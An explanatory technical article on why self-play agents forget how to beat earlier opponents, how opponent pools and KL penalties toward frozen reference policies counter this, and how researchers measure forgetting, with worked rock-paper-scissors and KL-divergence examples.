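# Preventing forgetting in self-play with a KL penalty toward frozen reference policies

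## Self-play, opponent pools and reference policies

Self-play trains an AI agent against current or earlier copies of itself. It has produced programs stronger than human experts at Go, chess and poker, and researchers also apply it to simulated driving and language models. The opponents change as the agent changes, and the agent can lose the ability to beat opponents it beat before. One remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from that of a fixed policy, called the frozen reference policy. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

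### Policies, rewards and best responses

A policy, written π, gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. A reward is a number that the agent receives for what happens in the game. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

Rock-paper-scissors has one situation and three actions, so a policy for it is just three probabilities, in the order rock, paper, scissors. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, scores the game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These are the row player's payoffs:

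| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), rock earns 0 a round on average, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors loses 0.25. Paper is the best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose uniformly at random, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and each earns 0 on average.

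A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the equilibrium value a best-responding opponent can win against it. The uniform strategy has exploitability 0, the rock-favouring one 0.25, and always choosing rock 1, the maximum. In large games nobody can compute exploitability exactly, because the calculation has to cover the whole tree of possible play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit of feasibility at about 10¹⁴ decision points, the size of one two-player form of poker, while Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰. The paper's alternative is to hold the agent's policy fixed and train a second agent to beat it. The second agent's winnings are an estimate of exploitability, usually a low one, since a better opponent may exist.

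Match results are a poor guide to exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 episodes of Leduc poker, a small variant used in research. A near-equilibrium program won 0.72 per game against it, but a best response would have won about 2.39, slightly more than a best response could win against a player who acts at random. Exploitability can also mislead, because a strong chess program with one losing line gets the same worst possible score as a program that always resigns.

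Agents seldom compute a best response outright. In policy-gradient training the agent plays many rounds with its current policy, compares the return from each action with the policy's average return, and shifts its parameters θ so that better-than-average actions become more probable. The direction of the shift is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right],$$

where the advantage A(s,a) is the expected return from action a in situation s, minus the average there. Suppose the agent starts out uniform and the opponent always plays rock. The advantages of rock, paper and scissors are 0, +1 and −1, so the update raises paper and lowers scissors. Against an opponent who always plays paper they would be −1, 0 and +1. The update depends entirely on who is sitting across the table at the time.

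### Self-play and the opponent pool

In a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a single policy can play both sides. Murphy gives the example of chess, where the network that chooses one player's move can also choose the other's if the records of the two players' pieces are swapped. For each side, the opponent is part of the environment, so every update to the policy changes that environment.

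A snapshot is a saved copy of an agent with its parameters frozen. The opponent pool is the population of current agents and snapshots from which a training run draws its opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several rules for choosing opponents. The simplest always picks the latest version of the agent. Fictitious self-play, in its recent form, draws uniformly from the agent's whole history. An intermediate rule has a parameter δ from 0 to 1 and draws only from the most recent 1 − δ share of past versions. Prioritised rules use win rates to choose opponents, and can favour the snapshots that beat the learner most often.

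What the agent learns depends heavily on this choice. Zhang and colleagues trace one method, double oracle, through rock-paper-scissors. The pool starts with a policy that always plays rock. At each step, the method finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to the pool and adds a best response to it. It first adds paper, which beats rock. With rock and paper in the pool, the restricted equilibrium is to always play paper, so the method adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture, and the method adds that mixture. Without the older policies in the pool, it would have added rock, the best response to scissors alone.

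### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks also forget for reasons unrelated to opponents. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two, and after a single learning trial it no longer answered the old problems properly. Its performance got worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

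The usual explanation for forgetting is that a network stores what it has learned in shared parameters, so learning new material disturbs the old. Forgetting was catastrophic when networks learned the material in sequence, but not when they learned it all together. Self-play against the latest version is also sequential, while an opponent pool mixes old opponents back in.

Forgetting reflects a tension between stability, the retention of old abilities, and plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. A lookup table is perfectly stable but cannot generalise to inputs it has never stored. A network with all its parameters fixed is also stable but learns nothing. Remedies compromise between the two. Rehearsal retrains the network on some of the old material, while elastic weight consolidation slows changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. A KL penalty instead constrains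 the network's outputs, so the parameters can change a lot with little penalty as long as the action probabilities stay close to those of the reference policy.

In self-play, an agent forgets when it does worse against an opponent, or on a task, than it did earlier in training. It can forget even as it improves overall. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors agent that always plays paper moves to the uniform equilibrium, its result against a rock player drops from +1 to 0, which is forgetting, but its exploitability improves from 1 to 0. Detecting the loss requires testing the agent against the rock player again.

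### KL divergence and the penalised objective

For two distributions P and Q over the same actions, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It equals zero when the distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because exchanging P and Q generally changes the answer. Write τ for the frozen reference policy, and let it be the rock-favouring player from before, τ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Let the learning agent have moved to π = (0.5, 0.48, 0.02), so that it still plays rock half the time but has almost given up scissors. Reverse KL takes the average over the current policy's actions:

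$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.5}+0.48\ln\tfrac{0.48}{0.25}+0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.25}\approx 0+0.31-0.05=0.26.$$

Forward KL takes it over the reference's actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.5}+0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.48}+0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.02}\approx 0-0.16+0.63=0.47.$$

Forward KL is larger than reverse KL because of scissors, whose term is −0.05 in reverse KL and 0.63 in forward KL. That increase outweighs the fall in the paper term from 0.31 to −0.16. The agent rarely plays scissors, so reverse KL gives it little weight, whereas forward KL weights it by the reference's 25%. If the agent stopped playing scissors and split its play between rock and paper, reverse KL would rise only to 0.35, but forward KL would become infinite. Reverse KL becomes infinite when the agent uses an action to which the reference gives zero probability.

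The basic objective is expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

The number λ is the penalty strength. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses this expression to plan moves in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest. Training algorithms use it too. Some papers call τ an anchor or a magnet, and some write λ as α or β.

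Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade. Let the opponent always play rock, and compare three policies under two values of λ:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL(π‖τ) | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Always paper | 1 | 1.39 | −0.39 | 0.86 |

With λ = 1, always playing paper scores worse than not learning anything. With λ = 0.1 it is the best of the three.

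Most games have many situations, so the penalty averages the divergence over them, and the designer must choose which ones to include. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated drivers with the forward form of the penalty and averages over the situations that the learning agent reaches, not those in the human recordings. The reference policy therefore has to supply action probabilities in situations where it may have had little or no training data.

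Many training algorithms contain another KL term, easily confused with this one, that compares the new policy with the policy just before the update. It limits the size of each update but not the total distance the policy moves, since many small steps can end anywhere. Murphy describes magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm for two-player games that has one KL term toward the previous policy and another toward a separate reference.

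### Where reference policies come from

In games, reference policies most often come from imitating people. A network learns from records of human play to give high probability to the moves people made. The amount of data varies widely. For chess, Jacob and colleagues used existing imitation models, each trained on roughly 10 million online games, and for Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. Cornelisse and colleagues got useful reference policies for driving from 30 minutes of recordings. Imitations tend to be weaker than the people they copy. The strongest of the chess models learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, and in all but the fastest games it appeared to play below the average of that group. A penalty toward such a reference pulls the agent toward the reference's mistakes as well as its good moves.

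A penalty toward a fixed imitation policy applies at every update of self-play, whereas merely starting from that policy leaves no term in later updates to draw the agent back to it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes the intuitive appeal of starting self-play from an imitation policy to get an agent that is both strong and human-like, but its own method uses such a penalty.

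Earlier snapshots of the agent can also serve as reference policies. In Regularised Nash Dynamics, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues survey, the policies that define the penalty come from the same population as the opponents. For language models, the reference is usually the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts. Murphy's reason for the penalty is that the model may otherwise overfit to peculiarities of the reward function.

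### Frozen references and frozen opponents

A snapshot can be used in training as an opponent or as a reference, with very different effects. Suppose a snapshot plays rock 98% of the time. If it is a frozen opponent, its moves affect the learner's reward, so the learner shifts toward paper. If it is a frozen reference, it doesn't play. The training program computes the snapshot's action probabilities in the situations the learner meets and penalizes the learner for departing from them, so the learner shifts toward rock.

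Training against an old snapshot rewards the learner for beating it, whatever moves the learner uses. A KL penalty toward a frozen reference instead keeps the learner's moves close to the reference's, and preserves results only to the extent that those moves produce them. For example, an agent that stays close to a rock-playing reference will keep beating scissors and losing to paper. Freezing the opponent also makes the learner's problem stationary, which is why Timbers and colleagues could use ordinary single-agent methods to search for a best response. Freezing the reference does not by itself make the problem stationary, because the opponents can still change.

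A training run can use both an opponent pool and a frozen reference policy, as was done for AlphaStar, an agent for the video game StarCraft II. Cornelisse and colleagues used only a frozen reference, an imitation policy, in their driving experiments. During training the current policy controls every road user in the simulation, so the other agents change whenever the learner does, while the reference stays fixed. They tested a single trained car among replays of recorded human traffic. It caused collisions in 2.1% of scenarios after training without the penalty, and in 0.7% after training with a reference built from 30 minutes of data. The researchers also tested the agents among copies of themselves and among rule-based drivers. No test included an earlier version of the agent, so the improvement is evidence of compatibility with human driving but doesn't show how much the agents forgot.

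## Why agents lose to opponents they used to beat

An agent can lose to an old opponent because training no longer rewards it for beating that opponent, because later learning has damaged the part of the network it relied on to win, or because the positions in which it used its old skills no longer come up. These causes can't be distinguished by match results alone.

### Training rewards wins over current opponents

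*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to run self-play. One agent freezes its policy while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player trains this way for four rounds, each lasting until the player finds the best response to its previous version. Version 0 always plays rock.

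| Round | Trains against | New version | vs 0 (rock) | vs 1 (paper) | vs 2 (scissors) | vs 3 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1: paper | +1 | | | |
| 2 | Paper | 2: scissors | −1 | +1 | | |
| 3 | Scissors | 3: rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | |
| 4 | Rock | 4: paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Every version beats the one it trained against. In round 2 the player switches from paper, which always beats rock, to scissors, which always loses to it, because against a paper player scissors earns 1 and paper earns 0. The objective includes no games against rock, so losing to rock does not lower the player's score. A lookup table would forget in the same way, so this kind of forgetting is not caused by the limits of neural networks. After four rounds the player is back where it was after one, and its exploitability is 1 throughout.

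Forgetting how to beat rock matters if an opponent plays rock again. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* that opponents can learn to exploit an agent that forgets how to respond to some behaviour.

A strategic cycle is a set of strategies in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain that self-play relies on the game being transitive, which rules out such cycles. Write φ(v,w) for the result of agent v against agent w, positive when v wins. In a transitive game, each agent v has a rating f(v), and φ(v,w) = f(v) − f(w). If each new version beats the one before it, the ratings keep rising, so the newest version beats all the earlier ones. Without transitivity, an agent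 that beats the last version may still lose to earlier ones.

Their disc game shows this with small updates instead of jumps from one pure strategy to another. Each agent is a point in a disc, here of radius 1, and

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1.$$

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v counter-clockwise to w. So v beats w if it lies less than half a turn clockwise from w, and self-play moves the learner clockwise round the disc. If the learner starts on the rim and turns 10° with each update, version 1 beats version 0 by sin 10°, or about 0.17, and version 9 beats version 0 by the maximum of 1. Version 18 only draws with version 0, and version 27 loses to it by 1. Yet version 27 beats all 17 versions just before it, so a researcher who tested it against the last dozen snapshots would conclude that it was steadily improving.

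*Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki et al., 2021) describes the same problem in terms of gradients, the directions in which training shifts the parameters. If results depend only on the difference between two ratings, a small gradient step that helps against one opponent never hurts against another. In the disc game, the gradient against an opponent at w is (w₂, −w₁), and an opponent at −w gives the reverse. If a pool holds both in equal numbers, the gradients cancel and the learner does not change. Keeping old opponents in the pool can therefore stop the cycling without making the agent better against any opponent.

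Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and the balance between them affects the results of self-play. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a team of language-model agents played Minecraft contests against an identical team for 20 episodes, with regular tests against built-in opponents. In a contest where the opponent's strategy has little effect on the team's objectives, the team's average points difference rose from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In another, where the team overfitted to its own strategies, the difference fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes. The researchers ran each contest only three times, and each test had one episode per opponent.

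### Losses that no fixed strategy can avoid

In a purely cyclic game, every strategy's average result over all possible opponents is zero, so wins against some must come with losses to others. Once a training run has completed the cycle, no fixed strategy can beat all its predecessors, and the best it can do is draw with them. The uniform strategy does this in rock-paper-scissors, and the centre of the disc does it in the disc game. Some losses to old versions are therefore a property of the game, and no training method will remove them without also giving up wins. A more reasonable standard is not losing on average to any past version, which an equilibrium strategy always meets in a symmetric zero-sum game.

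An agent that can recognise its opponent during play partly escapes this limit. Suppose a match lasts ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the agent opens with rock and then always plays whatever beats the opponent's last move. It beats the always-rock player by 9 points, the always-paper player by 8 and the always-scissors player by 10. A single policy can therefore counter all three opponents by observing their moves. But an opponent who works out the rule can predict each of the agent's moves and win every round.

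Other designs give the agent more help. In the simulated wrestling matches of *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), two agents meet over several rounds and can keep learning between rounds. A training program could also give the agent a label identifying its opponent, since the program chose that opponent, but the label would be missing against an unfamiliar opponent.

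### Learning about one opponent overwrites another

New learning can interfere with old learning even without a strategic cycle. For example, a policy might decide whether to attack from the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the situation, w₁ and w₂ are trained weights, and a higher score makes an attack more probable. An old opponent's opening leads to the situation (1, 1), where attacking is right, and a new opponent's opening leads to (1, 0), where it is wrong. If both weights are 1, the scores are 2 and 1, which the logistic function converts to attack probabilities of 88% and 73%.

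If the policy now trains only against the new opponent, only w₁ changes, because x₂ is 0 in that opponent's opening. When w₁ falls to −3, the probability of attacking the new opponent drops to 5%, as it should, but the probability of attacking the old one also drops, to 12%. Weights of −3 and 5 would have handled both openings correctly, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the forgetting.

Agents can forget even when they have no opponents. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent trained on a sequence of Atari games and showed no retention of what it had learned each time it returned to one. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) reports interference even between contexts of the same game, and warns that what researchers count as one "task" may be misleading. If one Atari game can behave like several tasks, a contest against many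 opponents probably can too.

Language-model agents show a similar pattern. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions through several steps of reasoning and tool use, and saved 100 snapshots over 500 training steps. The final snapshot solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks, or 62% more, were each solved by at least three snapshots. Part of this gap is probably luck, because a model that solves a task 5% of the time throughout training will usually succeed at least three times in 100 attempts, even if it has forgotten nothing.

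Agents don't always overwrite old skills as they learn new ones. In *ASH* (2026), an agent learned Pokémon Emerald while playing it. When the final version of the agent restarted the game, it got through the early stages faster than it had the first time, averaged over four runs.

### Old situations stop occurring

Opponents also determine which positions the agent sees. Suppose that early opponents in a strategy game attacked in the first minutes, and the agent learned to defend so well that no opponent in the pool tries it any more. The policy-gradient update averages over the situations that occur in play, so early attacks no longer contribute to it. If other updates damage the early defence, no training game reveals the damage and no update corrects it. This can happen only when situations share weights. In a lookup table, the unused entries would stay intact.

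The clearest measurements come from Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a task into situations close to the start and later ones that the agent reaches only after mastering those. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The starting policy could already do the last two, but it forgot them while learning the first two, before it had reached them in an episode, and then relearned them slowly.

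The same thing happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The starting policy had trained only on the game from Room 7 onward, and then had to learn the whole game from the first room. The researchers tested it in Room 7 throughout this training. Its success there fell considerably, then began to rise after about 20 million steps, when the agent was reaching Room 7 again, but never fully recovered.

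None of these tasks has an opponent, so applying the result to self-play is an inference. But the mechanism requires only a shared network and a change in the situations the agent faces, and self-play has both.

### Answers the agent no longer plays and answers it no longer has

A rock-paper-scissors player that has switched from paper to scissors could switch back in a few updates, because playing paper takes no skill. But defending against an early attack takes hundreds of correct moves in order. An agent may stop using that defence because another strategy works better or because it can no longer carry it out, and a match result doesn't show which.

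It is more informative to put the agent directly into the old situation, as Wołczyk and colleagues did with Room 7, or to time how long it takes to relearn. If an agent recovers in a fraction of the original training time, it had kept most of the skill. The Atari agent that showed no retention had lost the skill.

Wołczyk and colleagues also looked at the probabilities the robot policy gave to the correct actions for pushing an object around a wall. After 100,000 training steps, some of these were still high, but the success rate was already zero. The agent still knew parts of the task, but a long task fails if a few of its parts fail. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities had collapsed everywhere. When the agent later relearned the task, the probabilities did not return to their original values, which means it had found a different solution.

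An agent that stops choosing to use a skill can also lose it. The dungeon game NetHack contains a puzzle level that brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that is valuable later. An agent trained without protection for its old skills turned to things that brought rewards sooner, and its results on the puzzle got worse even when the researchers started it on that level.

### How researchers measure forgetting

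The simplest measurement takes the final agent and plays it against its whole history. A single average over that history can hide the thing it should reveal. In this invented example, an agent plays the same four snapshots at two points in training:

| Opponent | Agent's win rate, earlier | Agent's win rate, later |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 1, attacks early | 80% | 30% |
| Snapshot 2 | 60% | 85% |
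| Snapshot 3 | 50% | 80% |
| Snapshot 4 | 40% | 75% |
| Average | 57.5% | 67.5% |

Elo ratings summarize each player's results in one number. If the four snapshots have equal ratings, the agent's rating rises from about 53 points above theirs to about 127 above. The later rating predicts a 67.5% win rate against each snapshot, but the agent's actual win rate against the first has fallen from 80% to 30%.

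*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) describes a model trained on a board game with unequal sides. Up to iteration 75, the model won roughly 70 to 80% of games against its past versions with either side. By the end of training, at iteration 100, it won 86% as the attacker but 52% as the defender. Its rating didn't reveal this drop, because it climbed steadily throughout training. The drop may not be forgetting, since the pool of past versions had also gained stronger attackers. The researchers suggest that the rules favour the attacker or that defending is harder to learn.

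Counting beaten opponents has the same defect. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that defeats 499 of 500 opponents and ranks above one that defeats 498, even if the second beats the first. The paper's alternative, the dominance tournament, adds a strategy to a list only if it beats every strategy already there. In the four-round trace above, rock and then paper would join the list. Scissors would not, because it loses to rock, so the list would stop growing however long training continued.

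Testing an agent against old opponents does not show how well it would do against future ones. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), which evolved predators and prey against each other, distinguishes historical progress, measured against ancient opponents, from global progress, measured against opponents from the end of the run. With one of its algorithms, agents did no better against ancient opponents than against recent ones, no matter how old the ancient ones were. With another, agents kept making historical progress for 140,000 generations.

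A stricter measure is the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, which DeepMind also reported for AlphaStar. In the invented table, it falls from 40% to 30% while the average rises. Garnelo and colleagues define an agent's performance as its worst result against any possible opponent, which a finite set of past versions can only approximate. The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If an agent is exactly even with 100 past versions and plays 30 games against each, its lowest win rate will be around 27% by chance alone, so a low minimum counts as evidence only if fresh games against the same opponent confirm it.

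A full cross-play table records how every snapshot performs against every other. If each version beats all earlier ones, every entry on one side of the diagonal is above 50%. Strategic cycles appear as bands of wins and losses, and forgetting appears as a patch of losses to old versions. Filling the table for 100 snapshots takes 148,500 games, at 30 games for each of the 4,950 pairings. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) built one for a simulated badminton player with 200 rallies per entry, which still leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way when two players are close. In that table, later versions usually beat earlier ones, but with exceptions that the ratings did not show.

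Even this table covers only ordinary starting positions. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) studied TiZero, a football agent that had trained for 45 days. From random positions, it was stronger than all 48 of its saved earlier versions and three scripted players. The researchers then searched for positions in which one of those 51 players would do better than TiZero, and in about 90% of the positions the search produced, one did. TiZero's mistakes included passing to offside players and shooting into its own goal. Because the search selected positions where TiZero did badly, and each was scored on only four repetitions, the 90% figure is a poor guide to how often TiZero fails in a normal match.

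Exploitability measures how badly the current agent loses to the opponent that best counters it. In the rock-paper-scissors trace, it stays at 1 while the agent's result against a rock player goes from +1 to −1, then to 0 and back to +1. An exploitability estimate and a match against an old opponent therefore cannot replace each other.

Another option is to test against an opponent that stays fixed throughout the experiment. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained wind-farm controllers against adversaries that tamper with sensor readings, and tested the adversaries on the original expert controller. Under two of the three training schemes, the final adversaries disrupted that controller less than the first-iteration adversaries had. Self-play produced the strongest adversaries. Its controllers could also still run the farm with accurate sensors,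 an ability that controllers from one of the other schemes lost.

### Comparing ways of choosing opponents

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) tested several rules for choosing opponents in a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors. The agent sees the last three rounds, and whoever has more points at the end wins the match. For each rule, the researchers trained one agent for 12,800 matches, saved 100 snapshots of it and played each pair of snapshots against each other 30 times.

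| Opponents in training | Results against past versions |
|---|---|
| Latest version only | Beats the version just before it; wins and losses alternate further back |
| Uniform draw from the whole history | Beats most earlier versions |
| Uniform draw from the newer half | Tends to beat the newer half; loses to versions just outside it |
| Draw weighted toward recent versions | Cycles, much like training on the latest version only |
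| Equilibrium mixture of the pool (PSRO) | From snapshot 38 on, loses to snapshots 20 to 26, and increasingly so |

The results of the agent that trained only on the newer half of its history are the most direct evidence that agents lose to old opponents because those opponents are missing from training. This agent played the same game and used the same learning algorithm as the agent that trained on its whole history, but it started to lose when its opponents were older than any it had trained against. Its win rates were also more extreme, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to a smaller pool of opponents.

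The researchers proposed the weighted draw because a uniform draw from a growing pool gives the earliest snapshots the most games over the whole run, since they are available for longest. Under their rule, the chance of drawing a snapshot falls with the square of its age. In a pool of 100, the newest snapshot gets roughly 60% of the matches and the newest three together get more than 80%. Each snapshot ends up with a similar total, but it plays almost all of those matches soon after entering the pool. By the time a strategy is old enough for the agent to forget, the agent hardly ever meets it, which probably explains the cycling.

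PSRO belongs to the same family as the double oracle method that Zhang and colleagues trace. It forgot even though it kept every policy added to its pool, because a policy with little weight in the equilibrium mixture rarely serves as an opponent. Its settings may also have contributed to the result. Small changes to the rule for adding a policy made training take more than two days or left only one policy in the pool.

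Each table entry is based on 30 matches, so a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 points either way. Each rule also had only one training run, although the researchers describe the results as typical of many runs. The broad bands in the table are more trustworthy than any single entry. The researchers doubt that the findings extend to games with more players or without a strict winner and loser. One finding does match a Connect4 result in *BRExIt* (2022), where later snapshots of an agent that drew opponents uniformly from its whole history consistently beat earlier ones.

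Hernandez and colleagues also compared whole sets of snapshots, letting each side choose the best mixture from its own set. In this comparison, the agent that trained only against its latest version did at least as well as the others, because it had cycled quickly through rock, paper and scissors, and those three can be combined into almost any strategy. Its final version had forgotten strategies that its saved snapshots still played, so the forgetting would have done little harm to anyone who could deploy the whole set.

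Samvelyan (2024) notes in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that drawing past opponents uniformly uses many training games on opponents too weak to teach the agent anything. Ding trained a badminton agent for 3 million steps mostly against recent versions of itself, then switched to a pool in which 70% of the opponents came from a broad range of its history, with newer ones still favoured. Across five runs, ratings levelled off at around 3 million steps without the switch and at 5 to 6 million with it. This is a gain in playing strength, but Ding reports detailed cross-play results for only one run, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the gain came from forgetting less.

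## How a KL penalty preserves the reference's behaviour

A KL penalty can protect an old skill without old opponents, unlike an opponent pool. How much of the reference's behaviour survives depends on the penalty's direction, its strength λ and the situations where the training program computes it.

### The best policy under reverse KL

Take a single situation, and let Q(a) be the expected return from action a against the agent's current opponents. With the reverse penalty, the agent maximises

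$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

A small increase in π(a) changes J at the rate Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. At the optimum this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Setting the rates equal and solving for π(a) gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

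No other policy does as well as π*. For any policy π, the shortfall λ ln Z − J(π) equals λ KL(π‖π*), which is zero only when π is π* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, appendix).

Suppose the reference is τ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the returns are Q = (0, 1, 0). With λ = 1, the three weights τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.2, and dividing them by their sum gives a policy of about (0.33, 0.54, 0.13). With λ = 0.2, the second weight grows to 44.5 and the policy becomes (0.011, 0.985, 0.004).

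The first and third actions keep the reference's ratio of 5 to 2 under both settings, because they earn the same return. If all three actions earned the same return, the optimal policy would be τ. Only the ratio Q/λ matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving λ. A value of λ from one game is therefore a poor guide for another game whose rewards are scaled differently.

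### The best policy under forward KL

With the forward penalty, λ KL(τ‖π), the rate of change is Q(a) + λτ(a)/π(a). Setting it equal to a constant μ for every action gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\mu-Q(a)},$$

where μ is larger than every Q(a) and makes the probabilities sum to one. There is usually no simple formula for μ. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, prove that it lies between the largest value of Q(a) + λτ(a) and the largest Q(a) plus λ, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving that interval. In the example above, μ is about 1.55 when λ = 1 and about 1.07 when λ = 0.2.

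| λ | Optimum under reverse KL | Optimum under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.54, 0.13) | (0.32, 0.55, 0.13) |
| 0.2 | (0.011, 0.985, 0.004) | (0.094, 0.869, 0.037) |
| 0.05 | (0.000000003, ≈1, 0.000000001) | (0.025, 0.966, 0.010) |

The direction of the KL penalty hardly matters when the penalty is strong. As its weight λ shrinks, the probability of unrewarded actions falls exponentially fast under reverse KL, but only roughly in proportion to λ under forward KL.

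### How much probability an abandoned action keeps

Both formulas guarantee a minimum probability for an action whose return is Δ below the best. Under reverse KL, Z is at most exp(Q/λ) for the best action, so

$$\pi^*(a)\ \ge\ \tau(a)\,e^{-\Delta/\lambda}.$$

Under forward KL, μ is at most the best return plus λ, so

$$\pi^*(a)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\lambda+\Delta}.$$

For an action that the reference plays 20% of the time, with Δ = 1 and λ = 0.1, its minimum probability is about 0.000009 under reverse KL and 0.018 under forward KL.

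This matters if the opponents later change and the abandoned action becomes the best one again. A policy-gradient agent learns from the actions it samples. At these minimum probabilities, 10,000 visits to the situation would produce about 180 samples of the action under forward KL and probably none under reverse KL.

The forward and reverse penalties themselves also differ in how strongly they pull the policy toward the reference. Most policy networks output a score for each action and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. With respect to an action's score, the forward penalty has gradient λ(π(a) − τ(a)) and the reverse penalty has gradient λπ(a)[ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − KL(π‖τ)]. Suppose the action's probability has dropped to 0.00001, the reference gives it 0.2, and both policies put the rest on one other action. Without the factor λ, the forward gradient is −0.2 and the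 reverse gradient is about −0.0001, so the reverse penalty restores such a rare action about 2,000 times more slowly.

Forward KL preserves the reference's mistakes in the same way. If the action above is a blunder and the agent has 40 chances to make it in a game, with a 1.8% probability each time, it will blunder at least once in about 52% of games.

Jacob and colleagues used forward KL in chess and Go and reverse KL in Diplomacy, and did not find the exact form of the penalty critical. But they tested how well their agents predicted human moves and how strongly the agents played, and neither measure is sensitive to actions an agent almost never takes.

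### Adding the penalty to the loss, the reward or the search

A training program can add the penalty to the loss, the quantity it minimises when updating the network. The program computes the divergence over all the actions in each situation in the training batch. Cornelisse and colleagues add their forward penalty this way.

The penalty can also be applied by subtracting λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) from the reward after each action. Averaged over the agent's own actions, this equals the reverse penalty, but the agent's returns now include later penalties. For example, one plan might have a reward of 1 but lead to 0.4 in later penalties, while another has a reward of 0.8 and follows the reference throughout. The first plan has the higher estimated return, 1 to 0.8, if the penalty is only in the loss, but the second has the higher one, 0.8 to 0.6, if the penalty is in the reward. In a longer game, the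 reverse-KL formula applies in each situation, with Q including later penalties only when the penalty is in the reward.

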